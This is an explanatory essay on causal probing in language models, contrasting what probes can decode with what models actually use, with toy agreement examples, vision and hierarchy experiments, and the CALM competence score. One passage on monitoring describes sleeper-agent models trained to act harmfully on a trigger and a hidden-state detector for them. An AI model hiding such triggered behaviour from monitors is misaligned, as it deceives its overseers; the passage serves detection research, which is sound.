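# Identifying the features a foundation model uses for a task: causal probing and semantic interpretation

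## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large neural network trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. A language model represents a sentence as long lists of numbers, from which a researcher can often work out properties of the sentence, such as which words are verbs or whether the subject is singular. Only some of this information affects what the model does on a given task, and causal probing is a family of methods for finding out which. A researcher changes how the model internally encodes one property of the sentence, lets the model finish its computation, and checks whether the output changes.

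Much of this work has tested models on English grammar. In "The boy with the keys [lock/locks] the door", for example, the right verb is "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The plural noun "keys" is next to the verb but doesn't affect which form is right. Linguists call a noun in that position an attractor because it can lead a speaker or a program to choose the wrong verb. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024), the source of this example, calls the subject's number the causal property, because it alone determines the right verb, and the attractor's number an environmental property, because it varies between sentences without affecting the right verb.

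### Hidden states, probes and interventions

Nearly all modern language models share a design called the Transformer. The most common variant learns by next-word prediction. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the model receives a sequence of words and predicts the next one. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Other models, such as Google's BERT, learn by masked-word prediction, in which the training procedure hides a word anywhere in the sentence and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. Both kinds of model assign a probability to every word in their vocabulary, so it is easy to test agreement by checking whether "locks" gets a higher probability than "lock".

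A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the sentence holds a token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. At each position, each layer takes in a vector of numbers, updates it and passes it to the next layer. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. A mechanism called attention mixes in information from other positions, so information about "boy" can reach the position where the verb is due.

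Here, a property is an attribute of an input that can take different values, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. A feature is whatever in the hidden state encodes the property, often a direction in the space of possible vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Researchers who mean something inside the network also disagree about what it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the candidates.

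To find out whether a hidden state encodes a property, researchers train a probe. They run many labelled sentences through the model, save the hidden states at some layer, and fit a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the property is decodable at that layer. The model does not necessarily use a decodable property, and experiments have found some that matter little to the output.

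Researchers therefore use interventions. If Z is a property and z is its value in a given sentence, the intervention do(Z = z') changes the hidden state at some layer so that it encodes a different value, z'. The researcher passes the altered state to the next layer, lets the model finish its computation, and compares the new word probabilities with the original ones. Another kind of intervention tries to erase the property instead of changing its value. The "do" notation comes from the theory of causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the basic case, in which an intervention replaces the mechanism that normally sets a variable with a constant, so that the variable no longer depends on anything that used to determine it.

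Intervening on a feature is different from editing the sentence. Replacing "keys" with "key" gives the network a different word, which may change much besides the encoding of number. When we apply do(Z = singular) to the attractor's number, the input still contains "keys". Ideally, the intervention directly changes only how one layer encodes that noun's number, and any further change results from that one. Real interventions only approximate this ideal, but "use" is defined in terms of it.

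### Two models with identical hidden states

Suppose two language models, A and B, have each processed the sentence up to the verb. Let *s* be the subject's grammatical number and *n* the nearby noun's, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. At a late layer, both models have a hidden state whose two entries are *s* and *n*. The remaining layers turn this state into a margin, and the model produces "lock" if the margin is positive and "locks" if it is negative. The margin is 2*s* in model A and *s* + 1.5*n* in model B.

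| Sentence begins | *s* | *n* | Right verb | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy with the key | −1 | −1 | locks | −2, right | −2.5, right |
| The boy with the keys | −1 | +1 | locks | −2, right | +0.5, wrong |
| The boys with the key | +1 | −1 | lock | +2, right | −0.5, wrong |
| The boys with the keys | +1 | +1 | lock | +2, right | +2.5, right |

Both models are correct whenever the two nouns match in number. If the nouns match in nine sentences out of ten, Model B gets 90% right, so it could do well on a large test set without anyone noticing a problem.

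A probe recovers *s* and *n* perfectly from both models, but no probe can tell A from B because their hidden states are identical. The models differ only in how their later layers use that state. An intervention can reveal this difference even without a sentence whose nouns differ in number. In "The boy with the key", applying do(*n* = +1) while holding *s* fixed leaves A's margin at −2 but raises B's from −2.5 to +0.5, changing B's verb from "locks" to "lock".

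B is an exaggerated example, but real models have made similar mistakes. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested agreement in an LSTM, a type of network that language modellers used before the Transformer. According to Millière, the version trained only on next-word prediction did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors, so something was biasing it towards the wrong verb. It was probably relying on nearby nouns, though the errors alone do not prove this. BERT later performed almost perfectly on the same task, even with several attractors.

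The toy case suggests a definition. For a given model, task and set of inputs, a feature is task-relevant if changing the value of its property, and nothing else in the hidden state, changes the model's output on the task for some of the inputs. The new value must be one that occurs among those inputs. By this definition, the feature for *n* is task-relevant in B but not in A.

All three qualifications are needed. We have to specify the model because models A and B hold exactly the same information but differ in what they use.

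We have to specify the task because a model can use a feature for one purpose and ignore it for another. In the sentence "The boy with the keys dropped [it/them]", where the pronoun refers to whatever he was carrying, the number of "keys" determines the correct pronoun. Model A may well rely on *n* here even though it ignores *n* when choosing a verb. How we describe the task also matters. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to getting through the maze, but it may be relevant if the rat's task is finding food and it could climb a rough wall to get out.

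Task relevance also depends on the set of inputs. Suppose the set contains only sentences like "The boy [lock/locks] the door", which have no second noun, and that *n* is 0 for all of them. B's margin is then *s*, and B is always right. Because *n* never takes another value on these inputs, it is not task-relevant on this set, even for B. A researcher could still set *n* to +1 and make B choose the wrong verb, but that would show what B does in a state that none of these sentences produces.

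Whether a model uses a feature also depends on how we measure the output. Switching *s* moves B's margin by 2 every time, but it doesn't change the verb in any of the table's four sentences, because the 1.5*n* term always outweighs it. So B uses the subject's number if the output is the margin, but not if the output is the chosen word. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* makes the measure part of the task, which it defines as a set of inputs together with a standard for how good each output is. That seems right, and it means that two experiments can reach different conclusions about what a model uses because one measured probabilities and the other measured final answers.

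Being used is also different from being useful. Baker and colleagues separate four claims about an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format the rest of the system could exploit, and the system actually uses it. For agreement, *s* is useful and *n* is not. This is a fact about English, so it holds for both models, but B still uses *n*. Information can also be present without being in an exploitable format. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to do a lot more processing before that information is easy to read out. In the toy models, both numbers are in a convenient format, but A uses only one of them.

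A change in output is evidence that a model uses a property when it is the kind of change we would expect from intervening on that property. Harding credits a referee with this example. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children", and a researcher erases the subject's number from the hidden state. If the model then splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are", that is evidence that it was using number. If it switches to 99% "was", the output has changed and may have got worse, but the change has nothing to do with number, since "was" is also singular. More likely, the intervention damaged something else.

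### Is a used feature a representation?

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than just varying with it. A person's heart rate varies with their anxiety, but few would say it represents anxiety the way a map represents a city. In Nicholas Shea's influential 2018 account, a state represents something when it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a task it has learned or been selected for. Harding draws on Shea to propose three criteria for a language model to represent a property: the pattern of hidden states across the task's inputs must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to misrepresent the property. Harding intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict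 definition.

A probe roughly tests the first criterion and an intervention the second, and a task-relevant feature meets both. The third, that a representation can be wrong, is less obvious. Part of the motivation is that representations should explain failures as well as successes, and a mistaken representation can explain a failure. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with people's tendency to see faces in electrical outlets. Imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to outlets that look like faces. If representing only meant carrying information, one could say that the area represents "face or face-like outlet", and it would never make a mistake. The response to an outlet counts as an error only if the area has a task, such as recognising other people.

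Harding's test for misrepresentation is to take an input on which the model fails, correct the value that the hidden state encodes, and see whether the output improves. Suppose A's early layers wrongly set *s* to +1 for a long sentence about a boy, and A produces "lock". If applying do(*s* = −1) makes A produce "locks", the hidden state had misrepresented the subject's number, which explains the error. Millière cites a real example from 2018, in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues took cases where an LSTM failed on an agreement task and adjusted its internal activations to bring a probe's prediction of number closer to the correct value. The model's accuracy rose.

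Model B makes a different kind of error on "The boy with the keys". Its hidden state correctly encodes *s* = −1 and *n* = +1. Setting *n* to −1 would produce "locks", but it would also make the encoding false. Baker and colleagues use the term "misuse" for cases in which a system does the wrong thing with correct information. Repairing this kind of error would require changing the layers that read the hidden state, not the ones that write it.

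Whether B misrepresents the subject's number depends on how one interprets its internal quantities. Taken separately, *s* and *n* seem to contain no error. If one instead regards the margin, *s* + 1.5*n*, as B's estimate of the subject's number, then +0.5 is a false "plural" and B does misrepresent it. But one could equally say that the margin is a flawless encoding of *s* + 1.5*n*. Geiger and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Suppose a network checks each pair and compares the results, but treats one particular mismatched pair as matched. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair. However, a procedure with the exception written into it describes the network perfectly and leaves no error to explain. To speak of misrepresentation, one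 has to prefer the simpler description even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible grounds for this preference: the simpler description may predict more, or a larger system may treat the odd answer as a mistake and tend to correct it. The intervention alone doesn't determine which description to prefer.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the third criterion because accurate representations can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success. Someone who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who sticks to the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. Whether a representation leads to success depends on the procedure that uses it, so Yetman concludes that misrepresentation on its own explains nothing. This is a fair point, and model B illustrates it,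 since it has the correct information but produces the wrong verb. But it does not show that misrepresentation never explains a failure. When model A gets the verb wrong because its early layers set *s* to the wrong value, the false value is surely part of the explanation, even if the later layers are too.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city, not just the one from the station to the shopping centre, so Yetman's conditions require robust behaviour related to the property in general. The restriction to one task is harmless if we only want to know which features a model uses on that task, but it matters if we claim that the model "represents grammatical number" without naming a task. Model A does not use *n* to choose verbs but may use it to choose pronouns, so an experiment on verbs alone would give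 the wrong idea of what A can do with the number of a noun.

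## How does this question differ from other aims of interpretability?

Finding out which features a model uses is one of several aims of interpretability research. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, sort this research by what it is meant to explain. Some of it explains single outputs, often through input attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed. They use "semantic interpretation" for the study of which properties a model represents and how these affect its behaviour. Causal probing and ordinary probing are both kinds of semantic interpretation. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of the operations the model performs on its representations.

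Davies and Khakzar compare input attribution to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through stimulus and response, without mental representations. They think interpretability is now going through a change similar to the cognitive revolution of the 1960s, which brought those representations back into psychology. The comparison is a little unfair to attribution, since many of its methods use the network's internal activations to calculate their scores, although the scores are still about the input.

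Davies and Khakzar also connect their division to the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels. The first level, computational theory, describes what the system is supposed to do. For agreement, that is to take the beginning of a sentence and produce the verb form that matches the subject. The second level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what algorithm it applies to them. In the toy models A and B, the representations are the numbers *s* and *n*, and the algorithms are the formulas 2*s* and *s* + 1.5*n*. The third level, implementation, covers the physical or software medium, which for a language model means particular neurons, attention heads and weights. Davies and Khakzar place both semantic and algorithmic interpretation at the second level.

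The boundary between the two is not sharp. Switching *n* from −1 to +1 raises model B's margin by 3, whatever the value of *s*. A researcher who measured the margin for every combination of *s* and *n* would recover B's formula, which is the algorithm for its last step. They still wouldn't know how the model identified "boy" as the subject, or how the noun's number reached the position where the model predicts the verb.

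### Four analyses of one sentence

Model B wrongly prefers "lock" after "The boy with the keys". What we learn about this mistake depends on how we analyse it.

To make an attribution map, a researcher can divide the difference between the model's scores for "lock" and "locks" among the input words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) calls this a contrastive explanation, because it explains why the model chose one word over another. In model B, "boy" contributes −1 and "keys" +1.5, so the map attributes the error to "keys". *diagNNose* (2020), which describes a software library for such analyses, gives a real example in which DistilRoBERTa preferred "approves" although the subject was "athletes". The subject did not contribute enough to outweigh the other words. Such a map is useful for finding which words influenced the choice, but it does not show whether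 "keys" matters because it is plural or for some other reason, such as "lock" being common near "keys".

Attribution also has problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites findings that some attribution maps highlight inputs the model is insensitive to, and that different methods can disagree substantially about the same input. It is hard to tell which method is right. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* treats the grammatical subject as the evidence that an explanation of subject-verb agreement should pick out, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) builds a benchmark of 29,000 samples around correctly identified subjects. This standard works only if the model relies on the subject. Model B gets "The boys with the keys" right, but "keys" contributes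 more to its answer than "boys" does, so an accurate attribution would look like a mistake.

Probes would correctly return "singular" for the subject and "plural" for the nearby noun in both models A and B, so they could not explain B's mistake. A causal probe could explain it, because setting *n* to singular makes B switch to "locks". This links the mistake to the number of "keys" and to the layer where the researcher intervened.

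A circuit analysis traces the components that carry out the task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model. It used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" and found a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons operate at the subject's position and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other eight neurons, in the last two layers, adjust the verbs' scores at that position, some towards the correct form and, oddly, some against it.

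To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right verb as a difference in log probability, which averaged 3.48. When they replaced the circuit's activations with average values, the preference fell by 78% to 0.76. When they copied in the activations from the other sentence of the pair, it fell to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to the other sentence's value of −3.48. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had earlier found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B, where one head writes the subject's number along a single direction and later neurons read it.

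This gives far more detail about the mechanism than a causal probe could. But Yao and colleagues chose the property in advance by using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. Pythia-1b fails on about 5% of the pairs, and in those pairs the other noun differs in number from the subject. The circuit shows how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not whether the other noun's number causes the errors.

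Their study also shows why the levels are worth separating. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by training step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in the last layer carried most of the number information. By step 18,000, a different head in an earlier layer was the most important. The model was presumably using the subject's number all along, so the answer to the semantic question stayed the same while the implementation changed.

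### Decodable and used

For our purposes, the most important contrast is within semantic interpretation, between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In Judea Pearl's terms, decodability is an association, while use is a causal claim. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding functional if the model relies on it to make predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not use it. They point out that a model can use a property in a hidden state only if the property can be extracted from that state, but that a property can be extractable without being used.

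Sometimes the information a model encodes but doesn't use is the right answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a task with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, against about 2% by chance.

A probe's accuracy does not measure how important a property is to the model. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes of the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, at the best layer for each. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so the scores have no common scale. The higher score therefore does not show that the speaker's identity matters more to the model, or even that it accounts for more of the hidden state. Correlated properties cause another problem. Many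 words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be recognising words instead.

### What a probe can learn by itself

The last problem is worse for powerful probes. Suppose a hidden state encodes only which word is present. A probe with enough capacity and training data can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "meow" a verb, and will then predict parts of speech accurately. The researcher might conclude that the model encodes parts of speech, when the probe has learned them from its training labels.

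Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used in the real task. "Cat" might get the label for adverbs, and would keep it wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then compared accuracy on this control task with accuracy on the real one, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

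A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra capacity therefore bought almost nothing on the real task, but a great deal of memorisation. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and left the real task almost unaffected, at 97.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. (Work on causal probing uses the same word for how little an intervention disturbs other properties.)

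The control can change conclusions about the model. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control was larger on the second layer, 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to recognise there.

A probe can also compute a property that the model never computes. Model A's hidden state contains *s* and *n*, and their product *sn* is +1 if the two nouns match in number and −1 if they don't. No linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, but a small nonlinear probe can. Its success would suggest that model A encodes whether the nouns match, but A doesn't use this property, or even *n*, to choose the verb.

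In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against keeping probes simple. They reason that if a probe can work out a property from the hidden state, the information must be there, so they see no difference between learning the task and finding the property encoded. Any probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the amount of information, up to estimation error, and the best probe gives the tightest bound.

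I think the argument is correct, but it makes the amount of information much less interesting. Processing cannot add information, so a model's hidden states can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, the hidden states contain exactly as much. By this standard, a model could encode all of the grammar without having done any useful grammatical analysis. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

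Researchers have continued to disagree about how complex a probe should be. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that Hewitt and Liang's criterion and a control proposed by Pimentel and colleagues mostly favoured the same probes in practice. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus, and uses both linear and nonlinear probes. Even a consensus would not tell us what a model uses, since even a linear probe can read *n* from model A.

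### A vision model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decodability with causal influence in a vision transformer. It divides an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each patch and for a summary token called CLS. The final classifier normally uses the CLS hidden state to produce the answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes on a blank background until it made no errors, then trained linear probes to predict the count from single hidden states.

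For the causal test, they used interchange interventions, which they call activation patching. They took an image with two objects, made a copy with one object removed, and ran the model on both. At a chosen layer, they copied a single hidden state from one run into the other and checked whether the predicted count changed. They did this for 20 pairs of images with various counts and found the same general pattern.

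In the final layers, probes could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that patch's hidden state had no effect on the prediction. This is the clearest case of decodable information that the model doesn't use. It is to be expected, at least at the very end of the network, if the classifier reads only the summary token, because the object patches can't affect the answer after the last attention step.

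For the summary token, by contrast, probe accuracy had already passed 90% in the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the patches into the summary token, so later layers override the swapped value. If so, the count in the middle layers has no effect because it is overridden, and we should be careful about concluding from one failed swap that a model doesn't use the information.

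The opposite mismatch appeared in the middle layers' object patches. Huang and Chang swapped the hidden state of an object present in both images, which left the number of visible objects unchanged. Inserting the state from the two-object image still changed the prediction from one to two, and the reverse swap changed it from two to one. Yet the probes recovered the exact count from these patches only weakly.

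Huang and Chang's larger examples suggest that a hidden state can affect the count while containing only rough information about it, which would help explain why the count is hard to read from the state. In one example, the original image had three objects and the altered copy had one. Inserting the remaining object's hidden state from the original raised the prediction from one to two at some layers, but never to three. A state that encodes something like "there are other objects" could do this and still be a poor guide to the exact number. The probes also had little training data, about 750 images for hidden states of 768 numbers each, though the same amount was enough in the final layers.

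The result shows that a probe looking for one particular property in one patch at a time can miss information that matters. A swap, by contrast, replaces everything in the patch's hidden state, so it doesn't show which property made the difference. The probe's failure doesn't contradict Lasri and colleagues' point that a model can use only what is extractable, because a different probe might still extract the information.

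### Hierarchies in language models

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested a more targeted kind of intervention, on facts such as Tokyo being part of Japan. They studied four language models and five domains, using only facts the models already got right. For each parent concept, such as Japan, they estimated a direction in the hidden states of its children, such as Tokyo and Osaka. They fitted their method on one part of each hierarchy and tested it on another, such as fitting on locations in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on those in Asia and Africa.

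The directions were scored on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is the share of test items for which the correct parent's direction matches the child's hidden state best. Causality is the share of interventions that make a new parent more probable than the old one. For "Paris is part of", the intervention subtracted the direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. It succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

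The table shows the smallest of the four models and the largest.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: causality | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

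Qwen3 14B is only somewhat behind on accuracy, but its causality scores for persons and organisms are far lower. Directions for organisms changed the model's preference in 12% of cases, compared with 55% for locations. Judging by accuracy alone, one would expect the two to work about equally well.

Two controls make it unlikely that the scores are artefacts. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels of the test items, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the directions with random ones of the same length reduced causality from 0.56 to 0.0014. They also tested whether directions fitted on one domain worked in another in that model. These directions often still decoded the parent fairly well, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the interventions almost never worked.

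The low scores show that these particular directions give poor control over Qwen3 14B's answers, not that the model ignores what kind of organism a dolphin is. It answered the test questions correctly before the intervention, so it presumably used some information about the parent. It may rely on a different encoding of the same property, or the intervention may have left part of the encoding intact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for a truthfulness probe, whose direction alone doesn't identify the features that drive the model's behaviour.

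### When decodability is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. If a company wants to know whether a speech model's hidden states would reveal who is speaking, a successful probe is enough to show that they would, as Shen and colleagues note. Someone who obtained the hidden states could train the same probe.

Monitoring is another such case. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a sign that the year is 2024, and then to do something harmful. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for them using pairs of simple prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They averaged the model's hidden states for each version and took the difference between the averages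 as a direction. The detector measures how far a new hidden state lies along that direction. The prompts included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99% of the time.

A monitor of this kind needs a reliable signal, but the signal need not cause the behaviour. It must remain reliable on new inputs, which high accuracy on a test set cannot guarantee. MacDiarmid and colleagues think their detector worked because triggered and normal inputs produce very different hidden states, which many directions can separate. This makes detection easier, but it makes the detector a poor guide for removing the behaviour, since erasing one of those directions might leave the harmful behaviour intact.

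## Why does it matter which features a model uses?

The features a model uses matter mainly because they affect its robustness. A model that chooses verbs by the subject's number will get them right in any kind of text, as long as it can find the subject. A model that relies on a feature that only correlates with the right answer will make mistakes where the correlation fails. Model B, which relies on the nearby noun, scores 90% on text where that noun matches the subject in number in nine sentences out of ten, 50% where they match in half, and 100% on a test set where they happen to match every time. Model A scores 100% on all three.

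Test accuracy cannot distinguish the two models on the last of these sets. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) starts from this problem. Behavioural tests reveal a weakness only if the test set contains cases that trigger it, and no finite set covers every weakness a model might have. But intervening on *n* exposes B's weakness even in a sentence whose nouns match.

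### Do causal features generalise better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out a mathematical version of the robustness argument in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* before testing it. Suppose a predictor has access to every direct cause of the answer, and these causes produce the answer in the same way in every domain. Suppose also that domains differ only in the values of the features, which may shift by any amount. Then the predictor that uses the causal relationship minimises the highest average error in any possible domain.

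This guarantee covers only the worst case. Suppose a third model, C, identifies the subject's number correctly only 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the other noun. If C uses the number it identified to choose the verb, it is right 80% of the time in any text. If it copies the number of the nearby noun instead, it is right 90% of the time in text where the two nouns match in number in nine sentences out of ten. The share of matching sentences would have to fall from 90% to below 80% before C did better by using the causal property, the subject's number.

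Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. One task was to predict whether someone had diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. They counted education and past smoking as clear causes and heart disease as an effect. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every column were more accurate than predictors that used only the causes, both in the original domain and in the new one. Using only the causes also did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains.

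In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026) found that a standard decision-tree method was 69.9% accurate in new domains with the causal columns alone and 77.0% accurate with all of them. They attribute the difference to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both the inputs and the answer and vary between domains. Poverty in an area, for example, might affect both what people eat and how likely they are to develop diabetes. A column that is neither a cause nor an effect of diabetes can still carry information about poverty, which helps the predictor in a new domain.

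These results should lower our confidence in the general argument, but they matter less for grammar. The recorded causes of diabetes only partly determine who gets it, whereas the subject's number completely determines the verb's number. Using "keys" therefore doesn't help a model that identifies the subject's number reliably. It can help a model that does so unreliably, like C, and some real models may be in that position.

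*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the internal features of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, can be used to predict which of its answers will be correct after a change to the prompts that should not matter. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered its accuracy from 96% to 91%.

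Huang and colleagues first used interventions on ordinary prompts to locate the features the model uses for the task. For each new prompt, they copied the value of these features into the model's runs on other prompts that it had answered correctly, and checked how often those runs gave the answer the copied value should produce. The higher this rate, the more likely they judged the model's answer to the new prompt to be correct. For comparison, they trained a probe to predict correctness from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

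Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the prompts changed from dollars to lira, the probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while the copying method's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. The copying method did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

This is good evidence that knowing what a model uses helps predict when it will fail, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from the choice of features. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the features the model uses, it scored only 0.693 on the lira prompts, so most of the gain there came from the copying. On ordinary prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the copying method scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues knew much less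 about how the model solves those questions.

### CALM and its competence score

Davies and colleagues propose CALM (Competence-based Analysis of Language Models), a framework for measuring how far a model relies on the right properties. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it in practice.

CALM starts from the distinction between causal properties, Z_c, and environmental properties, Z_e. Both shape the input *x*, but only Z_c determines the right answer *y*:

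x ~ P(x | Z_c, Z_e),  y ~ P(y | Z_c)

The symbol ~ means that the quantity on the left follows the probability distribution on the right. An unobserved factor can still make an environmental property correlate with the answer. For instance, if people who write about several things at once tend to use plurals throughout, plural subjects will often have plural nouns nearby. A model can learn to exploit that correlation.

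Which properties are causal depends on the task. The subject's number is causal for choosing between "is" and "are", but environmental for naming the broader category that orangutans belong to. Davies and colleagues therefore represent each task as a graph, with a node for each property and one for the answer. A property is causal if a path of arrows leads from it to the answer. From the graph, a researcher can work out how any intervention should affect the correct answer.

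The competence of a model M, given a task graph G, is the expected agreement between the two under interventions:

C(M | G) = E[ S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ) ]

Here M(x | do(z)) is the model's output on *x* after an intervention that sets the properties to the values *z*, and G(x | do(z)) is the output the graph predicts. S measures how similar the two outputs are, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over inputs and interventions.

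For the toy models, let S be 1 if the verbs are the same and 0 otherwise. If our interventions set *s* and *n* to each of their four combinations equally often, model A always agrees with the graph and scores 1. Model B agrees only when *s* and *n* are equal, so it scores 0.5, no better than chance, although it is 90% accurate on ordinary text. If the interventions instead used each combination as often as it occurs in ordinary text, B would score 0.9. The competence score improves on accuracy only by giving more weight to combinations that are rare in the data.

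### The first test of CALM

Davies and colleagues tested the framework on BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, both small and old models by then. They used 14 tasks about relations between words, such as "is a", "part of", "made of" and "used for". Each task consists of sentences with a blank, such as "A laser is a ... which creates coherent light", where the right answer is "device". For each task, they treated that task's relation as the only causal property and the other 13 as environmental.

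They trained a probe to detect each relation, then altered the blank's hidden state in the last layer, within a fixed limit, so that the probe would no longer detect the relation. They reasoned that a competent model should change all its top predictions when it loses the relation the task depends on, and keep them all when it loses any other. An intervention's score was the share of top predictions that changed or stayed as expected, averaged over lists of one to ten predictions.

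The two models were almost equally accurate, at 0.3099 for BERT and 0.3094 for RoBERTa, but BERT had the higher competence score, 0.381 against 0.334. It scored higher on 12 of the 14 tasks. Across tasks, the models' difference in competence tended to increase with their difference in accuracy (rank correlation 0.508), but with only 14 tasks, the evidence for this link is weak (p = 0.064).

As a baseline, Davies and colleagues imagine a model whose predictions change completely after every intervention. It would score 1/14, or about 0.071, because only one of the 14 interventions should change its predictions. BERT and RoBERTa score far higher, so the researchers conclude that both are much more competent than a model that does not distinguish causal from environmental properties.

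This doesn't follow. A model that no intervention affected would also fail to distinguish the causal relation from the others, and it would score 13/14, or about 0.93. BERT's own score is compatible with making no distinction. A model that kept 36% of its predictions after every intervention, regardless of which relation the intervention targeted, would score (13 × 0.36 + 0.64)/14, or 0.38. To show that BERT treats the causal relation differently, one would have to report its response to that relation separately from its response to the others.

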